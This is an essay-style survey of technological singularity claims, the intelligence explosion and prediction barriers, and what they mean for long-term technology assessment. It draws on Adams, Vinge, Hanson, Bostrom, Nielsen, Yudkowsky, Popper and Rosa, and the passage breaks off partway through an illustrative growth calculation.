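# Technological singularity, unforeseen consequences and the limits of long-term technology assessment

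## What a singularity is, and what technology assessment tries to do

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for earlier models of the world to describe. Most writers who expect one think machines more intelligent than people would cause it. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society. It is meant to inform decisions such as whether to fund a supersonic airliner or permit a genetic test.

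Both subjects concern how far ahead anyone can see. An assessor who writes about the next thirty years assumes that people can reason about them. If a singularity happens in that period, and people can know nothing useful in advance about the world after it (a claim called the prediction barrier), then the part of the assessment covering the years after it is worthless. A milder worry is that, even without a singularity, change may already be fast enough for consequences to arrive before anyone has thought of them.

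### Three claims under one name

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in use. One of them, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, is close to the opposite of some others. Most uses express one of three claims, a grouping that Sandberg credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom: that technological change keeps accelerating, that there will be an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines), or that prediction fails.

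Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, showed why these three claims should be kept separate. They support one another in their modest forms but are inconsistent in their strong forms. The strong claim about acceleration is that technology follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can date its milestones fairly precisely. But if prediction fails absolutely once machines outthink people, nobody can date anything after that point, and if an intelligence explosion occurs, progress leaves the old curve. Somebody who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling in the power of computer chips) to 2099 to predict what the world will be like then has therefore rejected the strong versions of the other two claims. Evidence for one claim may not be evidence for another, and each has its own history.

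The claim about acceleration is the oldest of the three. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) measured progress by the world's coal output and estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a rough check, he took the 30,000 steam horsepower that a traveller could hire to cross the ocean in 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. Adams concluded that an American living in the year 2000 would face problems beyond the range of any earlier society, and that a teacher in 1900 could do almost nothing to prepare him for them. He had already linked acceleration to the failure of foresight, without including thinking machines in his argument.

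Five years later, Adams tried to date it in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a January 1909 essay included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases and supposed that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years is followed by a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. Next come an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase of about four, which brings thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025.

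Adams left the true formula to the physicists. The results of his own square-root formula depend on the units used. Measured in years, a 300-year phase is followed by an electric phase of about seventeen years. Measured in months, the same phase lasts 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, so the electric phase lasts only five years. The series also doesn't converge on a final date. Repeated square roots approach one year rather than zero, so the phases could go on forever, and the end comes in 1921 only because Adams proposed no more of them. He is worth remembering for having the idea early, but his essay provides no evidence about the pace of change.

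The use of "singularity" for technological change is traced to the mathematician John von Neumann through a secondhand account. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam summarizes the conversation in one sentence, without recording who said what or mentioning intelligent machines. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that gave the claim about prediction its best-known form, concedes that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is consistent with this. He describes a crisis caused by technology outgrowing the geographical and political room that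 had made industrial expansion safe.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

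The definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but not that each improvement makes the next one as easy or as large. If better designs get harder to find faster than the designers get cleverer, the process slows down. For this reason, researchers now divide Good's loop into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production, and examines which of them would have to feed back for progress to run away. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because somebody has to build the factories.

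Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry and learn by reinforcement, much as a child does. He did not think he was in a position to guess the principles of later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design. This prediction barrier covers only the inner workings of those later machines and leaves open whether anyone could foresee what they would do to the world.

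### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Growth that merely speeds up need not have one.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time is therefore constant, as with Adams's coal power, which doubled every ten years. After any length of time, the quantity has doubled only a limited number of times, so it is still finite, however large. An exponential curve also has no special date. Observers in 1840 and 1900 both see a doubling every decade ahead of them, and each may feel that the steep part is just beginning.

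In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the thing that is growing, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an illustration that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff devised in 1985. Suppose artificial researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take a total of four years, at the end of which the speed is infinite. A thousandfold increase (ten doublings) takes slightly less than four years on this schedule, compared with twenty years at a steady two years per doubling.

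Economists often write both cases as one formula, in which the speed of growth is proportional to the quantity raised to some power. If the power is one, growth is exponential, and if it is above one, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that growth faster than exponential need not end in a singularity, since some curves outgrow every exponential without ever reaching infinity. Real feedback loops also take time, because somebody or something has to design, build and test the next machine. If each round takes some minimum time, however short, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so growth cannot reach infinity no matter how large the gain from each round.

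Sandberg reports that few if any writers find a literal infinity plausible, and Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes in one. The claim is that a hyperbola might fit events well for a while, perhaps over a very large range, before something stops the growth. World population, the standard example, grew roughly hyperbolically for a long stretch of history. One explanation is that more people produced more inventions, which then supported more people. The trend pointed to infinity in about 2026, but *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) reported that it was already breaking down, mostly because birth rates had fallen.

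Speed alone does not make the future unpredictable. Solomonoff's machines, for example, follow a timetable that is simple to calculate. The argument that prediction fails has to rest on the strangeness of what the machines would do. Speed still matters to an assessor because it leaves less time to find out what a technology is doing before people depend on it.

### Forecasting, assessment and planning

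Three activities deal with the future of a technology, and people often blame one for a failure in another. Technology forecasting is predicting which technologies will exist, when, and how well they will work. Technology assessment is working out how those technologies will affect people and institutions. Planning is choosing how to respond.

In about 1900, a forecaster studying the car would have tried to predict how many there would be in 1930, and their price and speed. An assessor would have asked how that many cars would affect streets, horses and the trades that depended on them, the air, and the places where people lived. A planner would have had to decide whether to pave the roads and license the drivers. Even if the forecaster had predicted the number of cars exactly, the assessor could have missed most of the important effects. A planner can sometimes do well despite a poor forecast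 by choosing something that is easy to reverse.

Unlike a sales forecast, an assessment also involves value judgments. Assessors have to decide which effects to count, how far to follow them, and whether a shorter journey for one person makes up for a noisier street for another. Two assessors who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the car was a good idea. This makes assessments harder to score than forecasts, so most of the scored evidence on foresight comes from forecasts.

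Some effects of the car came directly from driving: people travelled faster and had accidents. Adams, who described himself as an elderly and timid gentleman in Paris in 1904, wrote that he never drove down the Champs-Élysées without expecting an accident, and commonly saw one. Other effects were of a higher order, meaning they were consequences of consequences. Because people could travel faster, they could live farther from their work, so builders put up suburbs. Once enough customers lived in the suburbs, shops followed them, and a household without a car was cut off from places it had once reached on foot.

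The later links are harder to foresee than the early ones, partly because the chance of error grows with each link. If an assessor has an 80% chance of getting each link right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance of getting all of the first four right is about 41%. The links also depend on decisions unrelated to engines. Suburbs needed roads and mortgages as well as cars, and an expert on engines had no special knowledge of mortgages.

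### Kinds of surprise

People call many regrettable outcomes "unforeseen", and the word often understates someone's responsibility. An unintended consequence is one that nobody aimed for, though people may have expected it. No manufacturer intended road deaths, for example, but Adams and everyone else on the Champs-Élysées could see that there would be some. An unforeseen consequence is one that nobody predicted. An ignored consequence is one that somebody predicted but the people in charge disregarded or decided to accept.

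The distinction between ignored and unforeseen consequences matters because the remedies differ. Better foresight would not help with an ignored consequence, because someone had already predicted it and the people who received the prediction either paid too little attention or had too little incentive to act. More research might have caught an unforeseen consequence, or perhaps nothing would have, in which case the sensible course is to keep the technology easy to change. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. To show that a consequence was unforeseen, a historian has to show that nobody predicted it, and a single forgotten letter can overturn the finding. It is also unclear how exact a prediction has to be to count. For example, a critic who said in 1900 that cars would "change the city" did not foresee the suburban shopping centre precisely enough to help a planner.

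The things people know they do not know can be divided in a similar way, into risk and deep uncertainty. Under risk, people can list the possible outcomes and put a probability on each. An insurer with years of accident records, for example, knows roughly how many drivers will crash, though not which ones. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, and sometimes they cannot even list the outcomes. Good's paper contains an example. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the effect could be good or bad. He also raised the general problem of how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

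### What would have to be rising

The complaint that technology has become impossible to foresee is a claim about history, so it can be checked against the historical record. Fisher and Severini argue that even the dispute over whether advanced AI will transform society depends largely on how people interpret past technological change, and much less on technical facts about the machines.

Foresight is getting worse only if the share of important consequences that people fail to foresee is rising, though, and the number of surprises can rise without that. Suppose that in one generation new technologies have a hundred important consequences, and people fail to foresee thirty of them. In the next generation there are twice as many technologies and two hundred consequences, of which people fail to foresee sixty. People will report twice as many surprises, but foresight is as good as it was. The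 share is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of all the important consequences, foreseen and unforeseen. Memory also distorts the comparison. People who grew up in suburbs see them as an obvious result of the car, so old surprises drop out of the count while recent ones stay in. The newest technologies have the opposite effect on the count, because some of their surprises are still to come.

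The feeling of being overtaken is no guide, because people have had it for so long. Adams wrote in 1904 that the average mind had already succumbed to the complexity of science by 1850, and that people in every age had complained of being hurried. He may have been right about his own time, and things may have got worse since, or every generation that lives among new machines may feel the same. To decide between these explanations, we need evidence on whether the share of important consequences that go unforeseen is rising or only seems to be.

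## Whether anything can be predicted past a singularity

If the prediction barrier exists, people would foresee almost none of the important consequences past the singularity, however good their foresight had been until then. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued for the barrier at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He later softened the claim, partly in reply to critics, and the softer version is much easier to defend.

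### Vinge's argument

Vinge began by observing that animal species adapt mainly by natural selection, in which the world "acts as its own simulator". Animals that do something unsuitable die, and the others breed. People can instead test an action in their heads, for example by considering whether the ice on a pond will bear a horse before leading the horse onto it. Vinge thought that these what-ifs let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could.

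If technology produced an intelligence greater than that of humans, it would work through hypothetical scenarios much faster than people do. It would therefore replace them as the main source of inventions, including still more intelligent successors. People's mental models assume that humans do the inventing and make the decisions. Once that assumption was false, predictions based on those models would be wrong, and people would have no other models to use. The closest precedent Vinge could find was the rise of humankind among the animals.

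This argument covers less than Vinge's wording suggests. It applies to a model only to the extent that the model depends on humans being the most intelligent creatures on Earth. An engineer's model of how a bridge carries its load makes no such assumption, and it would work as well the day after a singularity as the day before. A model of the market for lawyers would probably be useless. Vinge wrote of throwing away all the human rules, but his premises imply only that prediction would become very difficult in some subjects and no harder in others.

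Vinge drew his evidence from writers of "hard" science fiction like himself, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. He reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans had stopped being in charge. Vinge had run into this problem early, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, something like the obvious sequel to his 1966 story about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account. The editor John Campbell rejected the story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

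Campbell may have been right that the story couldn't be written. But planners, unlike novelists, don't have to write a superhuman character's dialogue. Someone who can't write convincing scenes for a greater mind could still know a fair amount about how it would affect the price of electricity.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs very fast. People could reason about it roughly as they reason about a clever person who has had years to think. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge doubted that even a thousand years of life with a sped-up mind would give a dog one human insight. The prediction barrier depends on the strong kind. Yet Vinge thought that the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, so he evidently believed that some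 guesses were possible. He guessed that progress would be faster than in any earlier technical revolution and that human beings might die out. If they survived, their descendants in the machine world might include minds of roughly human ability that did nothing except process signals.

Vinge also predicted when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive. He expected it within thirty years, but the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been promising the same thing for the past thirty, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He based this mainly on the steady improvement in hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons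 might do far more than people supposed, in which case the computers of the day fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. If the minority were right, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further improvements required. He thus gave a date and a sign of failure for the event itself, both of which could be checked, and limited his claim that models would fail to its aftermath.

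### The 1998 symposium

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the essay. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. Most earlier critics had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but Vinge observed that this group complained most often about unknowability.

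Even supposing that change would become extremely fast and that superintelligence would arrive, Nick Bostrom was not at all sure that the world after a singularity would be unpredictable. He pointed out that calling it unpredictable means claiming that nobody can know what it will be like, which is much stronger than saying that nobody knows yet. The stronger claim is also awkward to hold, because if people could not anticipate how anything they do now would affect that world, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, for example by working to give machines decent values.

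Bostrom's objection does not refute the claim, because a claim can be true and still leave people with nothing useful to do. Even if nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted, someone who is content with the present and dislikes gambling could try to prevent or delay it. The objection does apply to anyone who says prediction is impossible and also recommends a way of steering, and Vinge came close to doing both. In 1993 he compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and can choose where to push, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear. In his reply to the symposium, he wrote that if the transition is gradual, speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death", which can be true only if some speculations are better than others.

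Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. If several independent ones competed, economics would help predict their behavior. His most ambitious suggestion was that the later world would depend on what the superintelligence valued, and that its makers would choose those values. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold when somebody builds the machine, and expect the world to settle into the state that best satisfies one of them. This would narrow the future to a short list of scenarios. The method depends on the makers giving the machine the values they intended, which Bostrom assumed they would do unless they made a serious mistake. He also acknowledged that it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value, and that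 people might be unable to imagine living in it.

Hanson objected to Vinge's suggestion that superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond a goldfish. He denied that understanding runs along a single scale, on which no creature can understand anything much more intelligent than itself. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas people can, and they have a general language and several sciences of mind. Hanson argued that even a very stupid computer can understand almost anything explained in enough detail, and that groups of people routinely understand and manage systems too complicated for any one member. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict with distance, as it always has, with no particular point at which prediction becomes impossible.

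In the open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney extended the comparison to insects. He argued that saying insects do not understand people is misleading, because insects do not understand anything. He thought a fairer test was whether the rules built into an insect work as well on people as on the rest of its surroundings. They often do. A butterfly that flees from large moving things will escape some of the people who try to catch it, and lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of what a far greater intelligence does, without understanding its thoughts.

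His example also gives some support to Vinge, because it shows that a model can be right about most encounters and still miss the most important one. A cockroach that is excellent at dodging feet has no idea that insecticide exists, although insecticide is the more important danger to it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen concluded that "unknowable" had to mean "unpredictable". He considers an event predictable if people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but anyone who followed the campaign could give Bill Clinton a much better chance than Bob Dole. By this standard, a world run by superintelligent machines is unpredictable only if every future looks equally likely, which Nielsen thought was a ridiculous assumption.

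Meeting Nielsen's standard is enough to refute the claim that nothing can be known, but the standard is low. A forecaster who gives one of two outcomes a 51% chance meets it, and hardly any planner could use that forecast. Nielsen was not sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which are a large part of what an assessor studies.

At the end of his commentary, Hanson quoted Anders Sandberg's warning that the claim of unpredictability closes off inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does among believers. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for analysing what might come after a singularity. Vinge did not quite do that, but he conceded a good deal. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that the strong claim of unpredictability was true. He was ready to defend a weaker claim, that superhuman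 intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He also described a superhuman that people might imagine fairly easily. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, and its advantage would be extraordinarily good intuitions, supplied by a vast amount of unconscious machinery.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the email list, said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later he complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. The complaint is fair, because one good prediction would refute the claim that nothing can be known, but "less understandable" is hard to test until someone specifies how much less, and about what. Vinge (2005) nevertheless kept the weaker wording in a talk, describing what lies beyond the singularity as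 "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He called the singularity itself the most likely non-catastrophic future but "not at all a sure thing". He still thought that one version of it might be beyond rational planning, an abrupt transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning.

### Limits on any intelligence

Nielsen also proposed that even if nobody can say what a superintelligence will do, people can work out some of what it will be unable to do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no machine will ever do either. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies an unknown quantum state, which follows from facts known since the 1920s. Existing theories may rule out many more things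 in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

Vinge had once suggested that after a singularity people could achieve any goal they could state, provided that success could be measured objectively. Nielsen persuaded him that some clear goals cannot be achieved.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists limits that would apply even to artificial superintelligence. It sets a demanding standard for such a system, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, but still calls it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Information cannot travel faster than light. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of it. An experiment on a living organism can go no faster than the organism's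 biological processes, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it. Logic also rules out any procedure that could determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop.

Chaos is another obstacle. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates it with a pinball bouncing between round bumpers. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five, so after twelve bounces the error is roughly 244 million times its original size. An initial error the width of an atom, about a tenth of a nanometre, grows to more than two centimetres, about the size of a bumper. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce.

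The known laws of physics let an assessor rule out a few outcomes with confidence. For example, people on Mars and people on Earth will never converse without pauses of several minutes. But Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from the limits they discuss whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. An assessor would most like to know about capabilities of this sort.

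Nielsen hoped that computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, would provide more practical limits. His one solid example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compressed description of it. Researchers have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in every case, but he noted that they had settled almost none of the field's important questions. Little had changed by 2023, when Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* reported that proving a problem hard seems to be a hard problem itself. Many of the supposed limits on computation are therefore conjectures, and one of the most important turned out to be false in October 2026.

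The conjecture concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. A solver receives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no choices, and must decide whether any set of choices meets them all. With n choices there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which for a hundred choices is a 31-digit number. Some methods are faster than trying every combination, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago, held that in the worst case every method needs at least c<sup>n</sup> steps, for some fixed c greater than one. Hundreds of studies relied on it. Then OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, under the title "The Exponential Time Refutation".

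According to the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), the OpenAI model's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). In the form c<sup>n</sup>, this makes c equal to e<sup>1/√log n</sup>, which falls very slowly towards one as n grows. If we ignore the constants that the formula leaves out, c is about 1.46 for a thousand choices and about 1.21 for a trillion. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the proof-checking system Lean has verified a version with a slightly weaker time bound, which is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. The running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers can also be solved easily, remains open.

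So Nielsen's method gave a wrong answer here. Anyone who in 2025 had listed much faster 3-SAT among the things no superintelligence could do would have been wrong within a year, and a machine well short of Genewein and colleagues' standard would have disproved them. The proved results still stand. It is sensible to treat a conjectured limit as a forecast with a probability attached, and in this case the experts had visibly disagreed about the probability. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an AFP interview, Ryan Williams of MIT recalled that he was already on record as doubting the hypothesis, while Paturi said his first reaction was surprise. Conjectures can also become firmer. At the end of the same month, Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, announced a talk by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz entitled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)". That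 conjecture says that even approximate answers to certain problems are hard to find, so a proof strengthens the case for a limit.

Even a proved limit may matter less in practice than it seems. Most such results concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate methods often do far better than that. A delivery company, for example, can manage without the shortest possible route on the hardest possible map. Refuting a limit may also change little outside the field. Impagliazzo expected the refutation to have immediate consequences for almost nobody except himself and his friends.

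### Predicting the winner without the moves

All of this concerns what a greater intelligence could not do. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people can sometimes predict what it will achieve without knowing how. His example, in *Belief in Intelligence* on Read the Sequences, is a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, which would all be different if the friend lived in another district, but he can predict where the car will end up confidently enough to get in.

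An ordinary prediction works forward from the present. An astronomer calculates where a planet will be next year by starting from where it is now, and an error along the way makes the answer wrong. The passenger skips all the steps and relies on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a journey, and knows the city.

Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all its moves. An observer who guesses each move correctly half the time, independently of the others, has about a one in a trillion chance of getting forty in a row right. The same observer can still be almost certain that Deep Blue will beat a beginner. Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for this combination, in which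 people become less sure of a program's next move but more sure of the result as the program gets stronger.

Arbital uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to show how this differs from ordinary ignorance about the moves. At every turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea, you give each of them 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move by lottery, using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. When RandomBlue makes a move that you thought unlikely, the lottery has probably landed on a bad move, and your prospects have improved. When Deep Blue makes one, it has rated that move above all the others, so the move probably has a strength that you missed, and your prospects are worse. Beyond your guesses about single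 moves, you know that Deep Blue selects its moves to win.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goal. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which by definition is more intelligent than any person.

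The proof establishes less than its title may suggest. It assumes that the person works unaided, since someone with a copy of the program could run it and read off the answer without being clever. It also applies only where greater intelligence makes a difference. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a superintelligence could surprise them only by playing badly. The proof rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy says people may still do better than chance, and he concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe.

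A planner can predict an outcome from a system's goal only when the goal is known. A passenger who doesn't know whether his friend is driving him to the airport or to a surprise party can't predict where he will be in an hour, however well the friend knows the city. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people know a system's goal imprecisely, or only in a form such as "make the world better", which hardly narrows down the outcome. Bostrom's forecast, which is based on the makers' values, has the same weakness.

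Competence helps predict an outcome only when one side has more of it. Knowing that two equally strong players both want to win doesn't help an observer tell which of them will. A future with several rival superintelligences might be just as hard to predict, even if everyone knew each one's goals.

Knowing the driver's goal lets the passenger predict the arrival, but it does not tell the people who live along the way which streets the car will use. Technology assessors usually work for those people. Traffic, noise and accidents are not part of the driver's goal, so confidence in the driver does not help predict where they will occur. Yampolskiy similarly says of superintelligence that any desirable result can be reached by endlessly many paths, most of which have bad side effects. The problem is hard to see in chess because the game has almost no side effects. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in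 *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows what it won't do in the rest of the world. We cannot rule out effects in this way for a system that acts in the world at large.

Even when a system's goal is unknown, people can predict a little from what almost any goal requires. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a huge alien machine. From its pipes and superconducting cables, they could guess that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Similarly, a planner who knew only that a very capable system was coming could reasonably expect it to need a lot of power, but could not predict what it would do with the power or who would have to go without.

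## Whether faster change shortens foresight

Vinge's argument depends on machines far more intelligent than people. Other writers have argued that ordinary technology invented by people already limits how far ahead anyone can see, and some of them think foresight shortens as change speeds up. The philosopher Karl Popper described a limit that does not depend on the speed of change.

### Discoveries that nobody can know in advance

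Popper was attacking "historicism", the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist can predict its next stages. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he wrote that he could now refute this belief "for strictly logical reasons". He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history.

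The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A chemist who could describe today the drug that a rival will discover in ten years, and explain why it works, would have discovered it today. The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe calls this the Popper theorem: we cannot know now what we will know later, because then we would know it already.

But forecasters can often predict technological progress without knowing what will be discovered. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast it from past prices. The price of solar panels fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, with an average decline of about 10% a year from 1980 onwards. Someone could extend that trend from one decade to the next without knowing which improvements in the factories would lower the price.

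Because of its first premise, the argument covers only those parts of history that new knowledge affects. Popper accepted this, and thought that social scientists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. A demographer can estimate how many seventy-year-olds there will be in 2050, because all of them are already alive. A medical discovery would have to be major to upset the estimate.

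Popper's limit was the same in 1600 as it is now, since people in any year don't know what they have yet to discover. To conclude from it that foresight is getting worse, we must also assume that new knowledge changes people's lives more than it used to.

### The shrinking present

Lübbe supplied that premise in *Die Nähe des Unbekannten* ("The Nearness of the Unknown"), a talk given soon after Popper's death in 1994. He argued that the more future knowledge contributes to changes in how people live and work, the less of their future they can predict. He accepted that information makes decisions more rational. But a decision also rests on assumptions about the world, which must stay true long enough for it to bring its intended benefits. In a highly innovative society, new information discredits earlier assumptions sooner and sooner.

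Lübbe's main example is a new technical university in Dortmund, which officials planned in the late 1960s at a cost of about a billion marks. Architects advised them to build a campus outside the city, with a central area where staff from different institutes would run into one another. After the officials had spent the first 120 million, the experts changed their theory and advised putting the institutes in gaps between buildings in the city. The half-built campus remained as a reminder of an administrative mistake. According to Lübbe, older and less dynamic societies did not make mistakes of this kind.

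The story is weaker evidence than he thought. The architects had changed their minds about what makes a good university, but no discovery had made the campus outdated. The same change of mind could have happened in a society with no new technology. Many medieval cathedrals, for example, took so long to build that they mix the styles of several generations.

Lübbe's other example, from the textile industry, fits his argument better. In the middle of the nineteenth century, a manufacturer in St Gallen could install new machines and run them for about thirty years, until they wore out. If he or his son had bought replacements in 1880 and, relying on that experience, planned to keep them for another thirty years, competitors would have driven the firm out of business. Machines were by then improving so quickly that a manufacturer had to replace them after about fifteen years, while they still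 worked.

Lübbe called the general process *Gegenwartsschrumpfung*, the shrinking of the present, and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa made it part of his theory of social acceleration. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, Rosa defines the present as a period in which people's past experience is still a good guide to what they should expect. The past is what no longer holds, and the future is what does not hold yet. Social change accelerates when these periods get shorter and experience goes out of date sooner. The present may shrink at different speeds in different parts of life, and in some it may even expand.

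Rosa distinguishes the shrinking of the present from technical acceleration, such as faster trains or computers. Processors can double in speed without changing how people work or who they live with, so a chart of processor speeds is not evidence that the present is shrinking.

For an assessor, Rosa's "present" is nearly the same as a forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast remains good enough to use. His thesis therefore restates the claim that foresight is shortening without explaining why it should. Testing it would require a measure of how quickly past experience stops being a useful guide. Rosa concedes that sociologists have not agreed on how to define social change or on which innovations count as fundamental. He cites the historian Peter Laslett, who distinguished nineteen types of social change and still thought researchers had to rely on impressions to judge whether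 social change was accelerating.

Rosa offers one piece of historical evidence, that people have complained about a shortage of time in repeated waves since at least the eighteenth century. He takes this as a strong sign that the pace of life has kept rising. But these complaints, like the complaints of hurry that Adams noticed in every age, would fit a steady pace equally well.

The argument also doesn't show that the future becomes unforeseeable when past experience goes out of date. The St Gallen manufacturer got into trouble because he expected his machines to last thirty years and they lasted fifteen. A successor who knew about the fifteen years could put money aside for new machines in 1895, and could plan with the new figure just as well as with the old one. When change is fast but regular, people have to give up habits, but they can still plan ahead. So whether speed shortens foresight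 depends on whether it also makes the rate of change harder to know.

### Fast growth and uncertain growth

Some arithmetic helps here. The two calculations that follow are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates of anything.

In the first, some quantity grows exponentially at a rate the forecaster is unsure of. Her uncertainty about the rate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so she gives a 90% chance that the true rate lies within 1.645s of her best guess. Growth at rate g for T years multiplies the quantity by exp(gT), so the top of her 90% range after T years is exp(3.29sT) times the bottom.

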